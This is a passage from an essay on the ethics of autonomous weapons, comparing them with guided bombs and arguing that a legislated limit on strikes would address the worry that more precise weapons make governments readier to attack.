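Precision weapons can make killing easier too. A guided bomb may hit a single building where older bombs would have destroyed the street, and a government that expects fewer bystander deaths may be more willing to attack. If guided bombs lowered wrongful deaths from 10 to 6 per 100 strikes, that advantage would disappear once the number of strikes grew by the same factor of 1.67. Anyone who would reject autonomous weapons merely because they might lead to more strikes should have the same doubt about guided bombs. Few people would conclude that armies should return to less accurate bombs, since that would mean relying on bystander deaths to discourage governments from bombing.

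Critics can distinguish the two weapons on other grounds. The crew of an aircraft with guided bombs still chooses the target, gets practice in choosing and can refuse to attack, so the arguments from skill and refusal do not count against guided bombs. Only the argument about easier killing applies to both weapons, and a limit on strikes would address that problem more directly. A parliament that fears 1,667 strikes could refuse to authorise more than 1,000, and if the army kept to the limit, the machines would still save 40 lives. But governments sometimes evade such limits, especially in secret campaigns, and a limit would not prevent a disaster that only a practised officer would have foreseen.
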